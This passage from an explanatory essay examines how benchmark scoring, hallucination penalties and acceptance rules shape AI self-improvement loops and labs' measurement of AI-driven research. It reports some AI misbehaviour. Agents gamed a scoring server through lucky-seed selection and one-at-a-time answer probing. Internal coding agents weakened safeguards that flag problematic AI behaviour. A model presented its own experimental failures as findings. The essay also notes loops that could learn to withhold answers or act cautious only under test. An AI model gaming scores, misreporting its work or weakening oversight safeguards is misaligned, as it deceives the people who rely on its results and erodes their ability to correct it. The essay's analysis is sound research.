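$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t=0.75$, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, while one that is 70% sure expects to lose 0.2 and should abstain. (The paper gives the cost at 0.75 as 2 points, but its own formula gives 3.) Under this rule, the extra line in the prompt would lower the agent's score from 30 to −36, and the loop would reject it.

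Exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues also want the threshold stated in the instructions for each question, and they want this done in the main benchmarks that developers already use, not just in special tests for hallucination.

### How ten benchmarks treat "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues checked the scoring rules of ten popular benchmarks. Nine give no credit for abstaining, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. An abstention can earn some credit there, but possibly less than a fair reply that contains a falsehood.

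Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and abstaining doesn't mean the same thing on all of them. On a science question, a model can naturally abstain when it doesn't know the answer. On IFEval, which checks whether a reply follows instructions about its form, a model seldom has anything to be unsure about. On SWE-bench, abstaining would mean reporting that it couldn't fix the bug, which is surely more useful to a programmer than a broken repair, but both score zero.

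### Two models on SimpleQA

A test can record abstentions and still end up rewarding guesses. SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions, separately counts right answers, wrong answers and questions not attempted. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the ideal model gets as many right as possible while keeping wrong answers low. But when people combine many tests into one average, they usually take only the share of right answers, which scores a wrong answer the same as an abstention.

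OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article that accompanied the paper, compares two of the company's models on this test. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The scores per 100 questions depend on the rule:

| Cost of a wrong answer | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | A model that always abstains |
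|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy only) | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| 1 ($t=0.5$) | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| 3 ($t=0.75$) | −56 | −201 | 0 |
| 9 ($t=0.9$) | −212 | −651 | 0 |

The o4-mini model ranks first only on plain accuracy, where it leads by two percentage points. Any penalty above 2/49 of a point (about 0.04) per wrong answer would reverse the order.

The last column gives a reason not to read too much into the newer model's win. The newer model was right on only 46% of the questions it answered, and under any of these penalties it would have scored higher by answering none. This scoring is a little unfair to both models, since the table applies the penalties after the models had answered, and a model told about them beforehand might have abstained more.

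The comparison also can't show that accuracy tests made o4-mini guess. The two models differ in many ways, and OpenAI chose an example in which its newer model looks good.

### Training with and without credit for abstaining

Training experiments come closer to showing that accuracy scoring causes guessing. *KARL* (2026) trained models on short factual questions, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. As the argument predicts, accuracy improved, including on questions from other sources, but the models stopped abstaining altogether and made many false statements.

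*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) tried a reward that also pays 1 when the model says it is unsure. A model could collect the full reward by never answering, but Qwen3-8B did not go that far:

| Test | Abstained after training | Right when it answered, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts about less famous subjects) | 55.2% | 22.3% → 40.2% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 27.5% | 49.4% → 60.9% |

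Before training, the model rarely abstained, even when it was wrong. After training, it abstained mostly on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, but also on some it would have got right. On GPQA, it answered 72.5% of the questions, and 60.9% of those answers were right. It therefore got about 44% of all the questions right, compared with up to 49% before training, so a loop that selected on accuracy would have rejected the trained version.

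*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) instead changes the mix of questions by including mathematics problems that have no answer. The reward for those is 1 only if the model says "I don't know", while abstaining on ordinary problems still earns nothing. If a share $u$ of the problems is unanswerable and the model can't tell which, abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering when $u>(1-u)\,p$, where $p$ is its chance of solving an ordinary problem, even though wrong answers aren't penalized. With a tenth of the problems unanswerable, the model should abstain whenever $p$ is below 1/9.

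### One good test among many

Could developers simply add a good hallucination test to the suite? OpenAI replies that one such test has little effect against hundreds that reward guessing. Suppose a suite has $n$ accuracy tests and one test that penalises errors, all with equal weight. If a more cautious version of a model loses $g$ points on each accuracy test and gains $h$ on the other, its average rises only when

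$$h>n\,g.$$

With the SimpleQA figures, $g$ is 2 and $h$ is 47 with a one-point penalty for each error. The cautious model would win only in a suite with at most 23 accuracy tests. If caution lowered the score on each accuracy test by five points, as it may have on GPQA, the limit would be nine.

A loop could also satisfy both kinds of test by making the agent cautious only when the question mentions a penalty. Meta-Harness did something similar when it wrote separate rules for test-writing requests whose wording it could recognise. The score would rise on the hallucination test without falling on other tests, and ordinary users would notice no difference.

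A test that rewards abstaining can still matter if it has enough weight, and at least one prominent suite now gives such a test some weight. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the company's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. One of them, AA-Omniscience, has 3,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) explains that the test was designed to reward models for abstaining when they don't know the answer. Accuracy on these questions makes up 10% of the index. Another 5% comes from the hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't right. Four other tests, worth 45% of the index in total, still score answers only as right or wrong.

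If the two OpenAI models had the same results on AA-Omniscience as on SimpleQA, their hallucination rates would be 33% and 99%, and the cautious model would gain 3.1 points on the index from AA-Omniscience. If it were also two points less accurate on each of the four right-or-wrong tests, it would lose only 0.9 points there. OpenAI's reply is therefore too pessimistic about this index, at least when two models differ as much as these do.

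The hallucination rate is also flawed, because a model can lower it by withholding right answers. In the latest results, from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right and has a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so about 12% of its answers are wrong and the other 9% are abstentions or partial answers. Its hallucination rate is 12/21, or 57%. If the model withheld one right answer in every 100 questions, its accuracy would fall to 78% and its hallucination rate to 12/22, or 55%. Under the published weights, the index would rise very slightly. A loop that selected on this index could therefore learn to refuse questions it can answer. The net score doesn't have this problem, because each right answer always adds a point.

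Other tests have become stricter about errors without rewarding abstentions. Artificial Analysis's version of the legal benchmark Harvey LAB gives zero to any piece of work with a material hallucination, however good the rest is. Google DeepMind's new Humanity's First Exam measures how often models get easy questions right every time, and the best model scores 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). Lucky guesses gain almost nothing on such a test, but unless wrong answers also lose points, a model still gains nothing by abstaining.

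### Pretraining and knowledge

Kalai and colleagues devote half of their paper to pretraining, where the errors begin, before tests play any part. In pretraining, a model learns to reproduce the patterns of a huge body of text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear there exactly once, they expect a freshly pretrained model to give false answers on at least 20% of birthday questions. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who showed that the share of items seen only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. A model that has learned to state birthdays as readily as they are stated in its training text will make up the ones it hasn't seen.

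This result applies to models that have only been pretrained. Developers then train them further, which could teach them to say "I don't know" instead, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the scoring rules discourage this. They reproduce a chart from OpenAI showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after pretraining and less well after reinforcement learning. So the pretrained model's confidence was a useful measure of its uncertainty, and later training seems to have made it less reliable. The chart doesn't show whether right-or-wrong scoring caused this.

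Better knowledge also reduces errors. A model that gets 79% right can't be wrong more than 21% of the time. In earlier results from 2026, the best accuracy Artificial Analysis reported was 57%, for GPT-5.5. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, which made the test harder on average, so the progress is probably larger than the difference between the two figures.

Claude Fable 5.2 leads on both accuracy and net score, but when it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time instead of declining to answer. The lowest hallucination rate is 4%, for two versions of Gemini 4, down from 17% for the best model in the earlier results. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%. That fits OpenAI's reply that a small model can find it easier to know its limits. In OpenAI's example, a model that knows no Māori can say so, whereas one that knows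 a little has to judge how confident to be. A low rate means little on its own, since a model that refused every question would score 0%. OpenAI also points out that accuracy will never reach 100% in real use because some questions can't be answered.

### Setting the threshold

No single confidence threshold is right for deciding when a model should answer, because a wrong film date does little harm and a wrong drug dose may do a lot. Kalai and colleagues accept that matching the penalty for a wrong answer to the real harm is impractical. They argue that even an arbitrary threshold is fair if the question states it, and that one model can then be the best at every threshold.

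If the threshold isn't stated, the choice of penalty can determine which model ranks first. When the penalty for an error is one point, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67. If the penalty were three points, its score would drop to 43, and a model with a hallucination rate of 4% would overtake it by answering just over 49% of the questions correctly.

Stated thresholds only help if models can follow them, and the first attempt to train a model to do this failed. The model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure largely to GRPO, a common training method that compares several attempts at the same question and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. If a model abstains on six of eight attempts and is wrong on the other two, each error loses 1 point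 at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9. But the standard deviation is also nine times as large at 0.9, so the division gives a wrong attempt −1.73 in both cases and removes the size of the penalty from the training signal.

He and colleagues left out the division. Large penalties then made training unstable, so they gradually scaled down the rewards for high thresholds, which doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. With a small Qwen model and eight benchmarks, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstentions from about 19% to 49% and accuracy on the answered questions from about 68% to 81%. The model responded to the threshold, but someone who asked for 90% accuracy would have got about 81%.

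Most people who use a chatbot won't state a confidence threshold. In Kalai and colleagues' scheme, ordinary right-or-wrong grading is the same as a threshold of zero, where the best policy is to guess. A model could learn to be careful when a test announces a penalty and keep guessing otherwise, unless its developers also decide how sure it should be before answering when no threshold is stated.

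## AI laboratories that measure research done by AI

An AI laboratory whose models help build their successors runs a loose version of the self-improvement loop. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, but people at the leading laboratories still decide which ideas go into the next model. Measurement matters even so, because these companies will probably find it easiest to give AI the research whose results they can check, and because they rely on their own figures to judge how fast AI is taking over the work.

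### OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes how the company measures its agents' work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) gives success rates for different kinds of task. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

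Researchers chose which jobs to give to agents, so these tasks are not a random sample of research. For the September report, an AI classifier judged whether each job had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the jobs whose outcome was uncertain. If agents received 100 jobs, and 23 of the 50 with a clear outcome succeeded, the reported success rate would be 46%, but the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 23% to 73%. The unclear cases are probably the ones that take the most judgement to grade.

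For jobs that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For jobs of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI updated its method for this comparison and warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, which could raise the rate even if the agents had not improved. For example, if researchers delegated only two kinds of work, monitoring and serving code, and monitoring grew from a tenth of the jobs to half, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 52% with no change in ability. OpenAI found that monitoring did grow notably between January and August. But researchers were also delegating more ambitious work, which would lower the rate.

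The success rates leave out most of the decisions about what to research. OpenAI sorts research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning accounted for a minimal share of the text that agents produced, and people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. (Counting text understates planning somewhat, since a good plan can be short.)

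The work that agents can't do limits how much they speed up the whole. If agents make a share $f$ of the work $s$ times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, research speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}.$$

Making half the work ten times as fast makes research as a whole only 1.8 times as fast, and the other half then takes up 91% of the time. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck, and it also names computing power as a limit.

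A success rate can also miss side effects. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. An agent could do something like this and still complete its assigned task.

In a survey in the November report, researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep their coding agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answers at least reflect how useful the agents are in work that nobody scores.

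### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tried a harder test, using tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The score is the share of requirements the AI meets, using the same requirements Epoch would use to judge a human employee's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the AI.

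In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports the November results for six models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% when graded by hand, although the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. No model met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

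A month earlier, the previous versions, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had both scored 65%. Their index scores were also close, at 166 and 164, but Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that they had different strengths. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, while Fable led in software engineering by 167 to 164. A near-tie on the index thus accompanied equal results on Epoch's work in October and a 17-point gap in November. The strong correlations between benchmarks don't rule out such a gap between models with similar index scores, because they come largely from comparing models of very different general ability.

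As researchers, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. In one pilot experiment in October, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the tested models. An automatic check might well have passed this work if it tested only whether the experiment had run and produced a report.

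Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. A self-improvement loop that used such a model as its grader could therefore reject the better work.

No model met the standard on any task, partly because of how Epoch chooses the tasks. It had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, models will keep failing the test even as they improve.

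The score also rises long before a model can take over any job. If a task had ten requirements and a model met each one independently 65% of the time, it would meet all ten about 1% of the time. At 82%, it would do so about 14% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, but most improvements in this range would barely change a score that counted only complete successes. Partial credit gives the loop more information about progress, at the risk of rewarding the easy requirements, which Hong and colleagues suspect account for a disproportionate share of the models' points.

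### Nine Claude agents and a single score

Some research questions come with a clear score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave Claude agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the performance gap recovered,

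$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{s-w}{c-w},$$

where $w$ is the weak model's accuracy, $s$ is the accuracy of the strong model trained under its supervision, and $c$ is what the strong model achieves when trained on the correct answers. If the weak model gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%, a PGR of 0.5 means that the strong model gets 70%.

The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, sharing their findings on a forum, and reached 0.97 within five days. Their work took 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000. People still contributed the starting points. Without separate directions to explore, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, but still reached almost three times the human score.

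The 0.97 is a development score. The agents could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked, and some used this to cheat. In the extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model that differed only by chance, kept the luckiest and trained the next generation from it. Agents also learned the correct answers to the five questions they were least sure of by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped them only when the limit was very strict, at about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

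Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) tested whether two of the agents' ideas worked elsewhere by applying them to mathematics and coding, where the task was to judge whether an answer was right. The settings could be changed, but not the methods. The best method scored a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was still about twice the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on coding worse. These results are good evidence that the agents had found more than tricks for one dataset.

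The test at production scale was less successful. On Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training systems, one of the agents' methods gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to Wen and colleagues it had scored 0.78 on the chat task, well below the best. The best method may therefore never have been tested at production scale. The researchers attribute the failure to how they extracted preferences from the larger model, and say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features specific to the data and models they were developed on.

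Out-of-distribution tests did not always expose shortcuts. When agents developed methods directly on mathematics and coding, some found shortcuts such as picking the most common answer to each problem. These also worked on the out-of-distribution questions, which contained the same patterns. The researchers recommend using several fields during development and then testing on entirely new datasets.

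### Will safety research fall behind?

Anthropic deliberately picked a problem with an objective measure of success. It says that most alignment problems are less neat, and that alignment research, unlike capabilities research, often involves "fuzzier" problems. This difference is worrying because, if agents can automate only research with a clear score, and more capabilities research than alignment research has one, AI will speed up the work of making models stronger more than the work of making them safe.

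The formula for bottlenecks shows how large the difference could be. If 80% of capabilities research and 40% of safety research can be scored, and agents speed up the scorable work tenfold, capabilities research would move 3.6 times as fast as before and safety research 1.6 times. These shares are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

A clear score is probably not enough to make a task automatable. OpenAI's agents completed only a quarter of the tasks involving code that runs models for users, even though such code can be tested for speed and correct output. Capabilities research also has vague problems, such as deciding which ideas deserve a large training run. If those problems are the bottleneck, its advantage over safety research will be smaller than the example suggests.

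Wen and colleagues reply that handing well-specified problems to agents frees people to work on the vague ones. That helps if laboratories use the saved time for safety. EconoTimes reports that staff contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute rise of any research area. OpenAI attributes the rise to new hires, staff moving into safety work and the aftermath of a security incident in July. The rise therefore reflects staffing decisions more than automation, and it measures effort rather than results.

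A more ambitious reply is that weak-to-strong supervision could itself solve the problem. Anthropic suggests that if agents found a method that worked in general, researchers could use it to train agents to judge work that is hard to verify. But researchers would first have to show that the method works on such tasks, where correct answers to check it against are scarce. The mixed result on coding and the lack of a gain in production show that a method that works in one setting may not work in others.

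Safety researchers can also try to make their own field easier to score. In a follow-up, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for ten alignment failures, such as deception, sycophancy and privacy violations. Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. Its best methods also worked on safety tests it had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. It closed 65% of the gap within 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model.

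This is the best evidence against the argument, because it shows that agents can make rapid progress on a fair amount of safety work. The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. On deception, Claude's runs closed an average of 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for six human proposals, but Claude's best method beat the best human proposal by only 20%. The people also had at most eight hours and could not revise their methods after seeing a score, while Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run.

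The follow-up doesn't solve the problem of choosing what to measure, either. Anthropic acknowledges that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and that it rejected methods only when they harmed a limited set of abilities chosen in advance. Agents could therefore make a model much safer on the ten measured failures while leaving an unmeasured one unchanged or making it worse. Anthropic also did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

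OpenAI also hopes that an automated researcher will work on alignment, but it says it can't assume that safety will keep pace. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded to that uncertainty in September by calling for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

### Perplexity as a yardstick for limits

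Companies that want to slow down together need some measure of how far each has got. Benchmarks are becoming less helpful for this. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update for METR, report that the abilities that matter for AI research have become more difficult to measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity instead, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to each possible next one. For $N$ tokens,

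$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),\qquad \text{perplexity}=e^{L},$$

where $L$ is called the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as unsure, on average, as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens.

Under the proposal, laboratories would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. OpenAI measures loss on a sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (perplexity about 2.7) and 0.91 for GPT-4 (about 2.5). A model with a loss of about 0.76 (perplexity about 2.1) began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses between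 0.70 and 0.68.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with nearly three years at the old rate, though the new rate is based on less than a year of data.

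Perplexity has advantages over a benchmark average. It needs no grader, so a model can't raise its score with flattery or a favoured answer format. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) considers perplexity a much better basis for limits than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

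But a test made entirely of OpenAI's code also contains a particular mix of code. A model trained on more code in a similar style would probably predict the sample better without being more capable in general. Anthropic measures loss on its own code, so the two companies' figures aren't comparable, and neither company can easily check the other's.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, because it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Loss covers only pretraining, so it doesn't reflect what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would not distinguish OpenAI's GPT-4o from its reasoning model o1, which have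 the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with equally good pretraining, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether he measured perplexity on code or on web text. If it held for the leading laboratories, a cap on perplexity would slow their progress by about half at most. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies directly to them, particularly if the cap leaves post-training as one of the few ways to improve.

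Kaplan expects laboratories to respond to a cap on perplexity by putting more into reinforcement learning, and warns that this "may be a more dangerous path". A limit has the opposite effect from a development score, because developers have to stay under it and so move their effort to whatever it doesn't count. Pachocki's proposal partly allows for this, since the limits would include measurements besides loss. Kaplan also raises the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories. Without such additions, a cap on perplexity would make models depend more on training against scored tasks, and the choice of those tasks would matter more than it does now.

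## Attempts to correct the score: new weights, stricter acceptance and changing evaluators

A self-improvement loop needs a score, so developers who distrust theirs usually try to repair it. The score may reflect the wrong mix of tasks (composition error), luck (selection noise) or a faulty grader (grader error). Most proposed repairs address only one of these problems, and some make another worse.

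### Weighting tasks by their intended use

The simplest way to correct a lopsided suite is to change how much each task counts. The coding suite described earlier had 70 bug fixes, 20 test-writing tasks and 10 reviews, while its developers wanted a mix of 30%, 30% and 40%. They could count each bug fix as 0.43 of a task, each test-writing task as 1.5 tasks and each review as four. This would remove the composition error, so the change that gained five points on bug fixes and lost five on reviews would lower the expected score by half a point instead of raising it by three.

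It also adds noise, because 40% of the score now depends on ten reviews. If the agent passes half the tasks of each type, the standard error of the weighted score is

$$\sqrt{0.25\left(\frac{0.3^2}{70}+\frac{0.3^2}{20}+\frac{0.4^2}{10}\right)}\approx 0.074,$$

or 7.4 points, compared with 5 for the plain average. The 100 reweighted tasks are about as informative as 46 tasks in the right proportions. More reviews would solve both problems, but reviews are hard to grade. Reweighting also can't help with a quality that no task tests.

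Developers also need to know the right weights, and records of what people use a system for can mislead them. In the bridge example, Gans also considers a user who can see which spans are long and crosses only the short ones. A developer who weighted the spans by this user's record would give the long ones no weight. Similarly, people may have stopped asking a chatbot for things it does badly.

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, look for lopsidedness without needing to know the intended use. They group a benchmark's questions by how similarly a model responds to them, then measure how evenly the model performs across the groups. Suppose group $i$ has a share $a_i$ of the questions and a pass rate $p_i$. It gets a mass

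$$m_i\propto a_i\exp\left(-\left(\frac{p_i-\bar p}{b}\right)^2\right),\qquad \text{Harmony}=-\frac{1}{\ln k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}m_i\ln m_i ,$$

where the masses add up to 1, $\bar p$ is the overall pass rate, $b$ reflects the typical spread between groups and $k$ is the number of groups. Harmony is 1 when all groups are the same size and the model does equally well on each.

If the groups are the coding suite's three task types and the agent passes half of each, Harmony is 0.73 because the groups differ in size. The harmful change raises the suite score by three points but lowers Harmony to 0.59, so a drop in Harmony could serve as a warning. But Harmony would make a poor development score, because an agent that does equally badly on every task type also scores well.

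Uzunoğlu and colleagues then removed near-duplicate questions, cutting more from benchmarks with low Harmony. Accuracy hardly changed on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but often shifted significantly on PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research. Pruning makes the groups more equal, but it can make a suite match its intended use less well. If 70% of customers want refunds, dropping similar refund tickets from a support suite makes it less representative. Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe the pruning as a diagnostic, not as advice on how to build benchmarks.

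### Averages that punish failure

Developers can also publish the lowest category score next to the mean. This would have exposed the vision model that became much worse at counting while its average relative change stayed positive. But the lowest category score is a poor basis for choosing between versions. If an agent has a 50% chance of passing each task in ten categories of ten tasks, its lowest category score will average about 26%, and which category scores lowest will be random. A loop could instead accept a new version only if the total rises and no category falls by more than chance would explain. Each category would need enough tasks to detect a fall.

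Some averages give extra weight to bad results automatically, and that can go badly wrong. SWE-fficiency is a benchmark of 498 tasks in which an agent tries to make existing software run faster. Each task gets a ratio $r_i$, the agent's speed-up divided by the speed-up that a human expert achieved, and the benchmark combines the ratios with a harmonic mean:

$$\text{score}=\frac{498}{\sum_i 1/\max(r_i,\,0.001)}.$$

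A task on which the agent matches the expert adds 1 to the denominator, while a complete failure can add 1,000. An agent that matched the expert on 497 tasks and received the minimum score on the remaining one would score 0.33 overall instead of 1. If it then became twice as fast as the expert on all 497, its score would rise only to 0.40.

*Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined eight public entries. Each entry's worst ten tasks made up between 58.5% and 82.8% of the denominator. For the agent that used Claude Opus 4.5, a single task made up 33.6%.

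These failures need not be especially bad. The benchmark scores a faulty fix as if the agent had left the program unchanged, so the ratio is 1 divided by the expert's speed-up. Failing on a program that the expert made 500 times faster therefore adds 250 times as much to the denominator as failing on one that the expert made twice as fast. The formula gives the most weight to programs that were very slow to begin with, and that weighting may have little to do with what users need.

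When the researchers limited each task's contribution to 2, six of the eight entries changed rank. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from first to third, and Claude Opus 4.6 rose from third to first. Opus 4.6 had beaten the expert on 258 tasks, compared with 212 for Opus 4.5. The researchers don't claim that 2 is the right limit. As with penalties for wrong answers, the right limit depends on how much harm a failure does. But a loop that used the official formula would get most of its reward from about ten tasks, so it would probably neglect the rest.

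### REUSE: a stricter rule for accepting changes

Stricter acceptance rules deal with selection noise. RRSI's margin for chance variation is a simple example. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more demanding rule, REUSE, for loops that use the same tests each round. Such loops favour lucky candidates and make so many comparisons that some are bound to be wrong. Later candidates may also be adapted to earlier results on the same tests, which ordinary statistical corrections do not account for.

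REUSE starts with a paired test. It runs the current version and a candidate on the same tasks and looks only at those where one passes and the other fails. If there are $M$ such tasks and the candidate wins $n_+$ of them, the chance that a candidate with no real advantage would do at least this well is at most

$$\sum_{j=n_+}^{M}\binom{M}{j}\frac{1}{2^M}.$$

The support agent's score rose from 62 to 67 tickets. If the new version passed eight tickets that the old one failed, and failed three that the old one passed, the formula gives 11%. That is weak evidence of improvement, but a loop that keeps every higher score would accept the change.

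Next comes the error budget. The developers choose $\alpha$, the largest chance they will tolerate of accepting even one useless change in the whole run. In round $t$, after $p$ accepted changes and with $K$ candidates per round, each comparison gets a share of

$$\delta=\frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p+1}} .$$

Part of this share goes to the paired test, and the rest goes to a lower bound on the size of the gain. If $\alpha$ is 5%, each round has one candidate and half of each share goes to the test, the limit in the first round is 0.625%. To be accepted, the support agent's new version would have to win ten of the eleven tickets. By the fifth round, after two accepted changes, the limit is about 0.001%, and a candidate that lost no tickets would need to win at least 17.

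The last part restricts feedback. The improver can study failures on separate development tasks, but on the test tasks it learns only whether the rule accepted a candidate, and never sees the scores or which tasks failed. The test tasks can therefore influence later candidates only through the sequence of decisions. With one candidate per round, there are 16 possible sequences after four rounds. In principle, someone could work out which candidate each sequence would lead to before running any tests, so the paired test is valid for every one of those candidates. The binomial coefficient and the power of $K$ in the formula count these sequences, so the budget covers them all.

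Sun and colleagues tried REUSE on a program that predicts types of forest cover. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to the program. The researchers repeated this 30 times for each rule, and used 50,000 separate examples to estimate whether each accepted change had really helped.

| Acceptance rule | Accepted changes per run | False acceptances in 30 runs | True gain, 2,000 test examples | True gain, 10,000 test examples |
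|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best-scoring change | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 | 7.19 |
| Keep a population of top scorers | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 | 6.85 |
| Test each change at the 5% level | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 | 7.23 |
| Divide 5% evenly over all comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 | 7.19 |

(The acceptance counts are for the runs with 2,000 test examples, and the gains are in percentage points.)

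Under the population rule, 20.7% of accepted changes were false, the highest share for any rule, while REUSE accepted no false changes. Yet taking the best-scoring change produced a program as good as REUSE's, so the false acceptances did little harm here. REUSE's advantage was a more accurate record, since the reused tests overstated the final gain by 0.05 points under REUSE and by 0.43 under the best-scoring rule. Dividing the budget evenly also prevented false acceptances, but with 2,000 examples it blocked most progress. REUSE probably did better because it is most lenient in the early rounds.

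Agent benchmarks rarely have thousands of tasks. Sun and colleagues estimate the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect as

$$\sqrt{\frac{2d\,\ln(2/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of tasks and $d$ is the share on which the two versions differ. With $d$ at 11% and the settings above, that is about 2.4 points in the first round with 2,000 tasks, but 11 points with 100. Many useful edits to a harness would be too small to pass.

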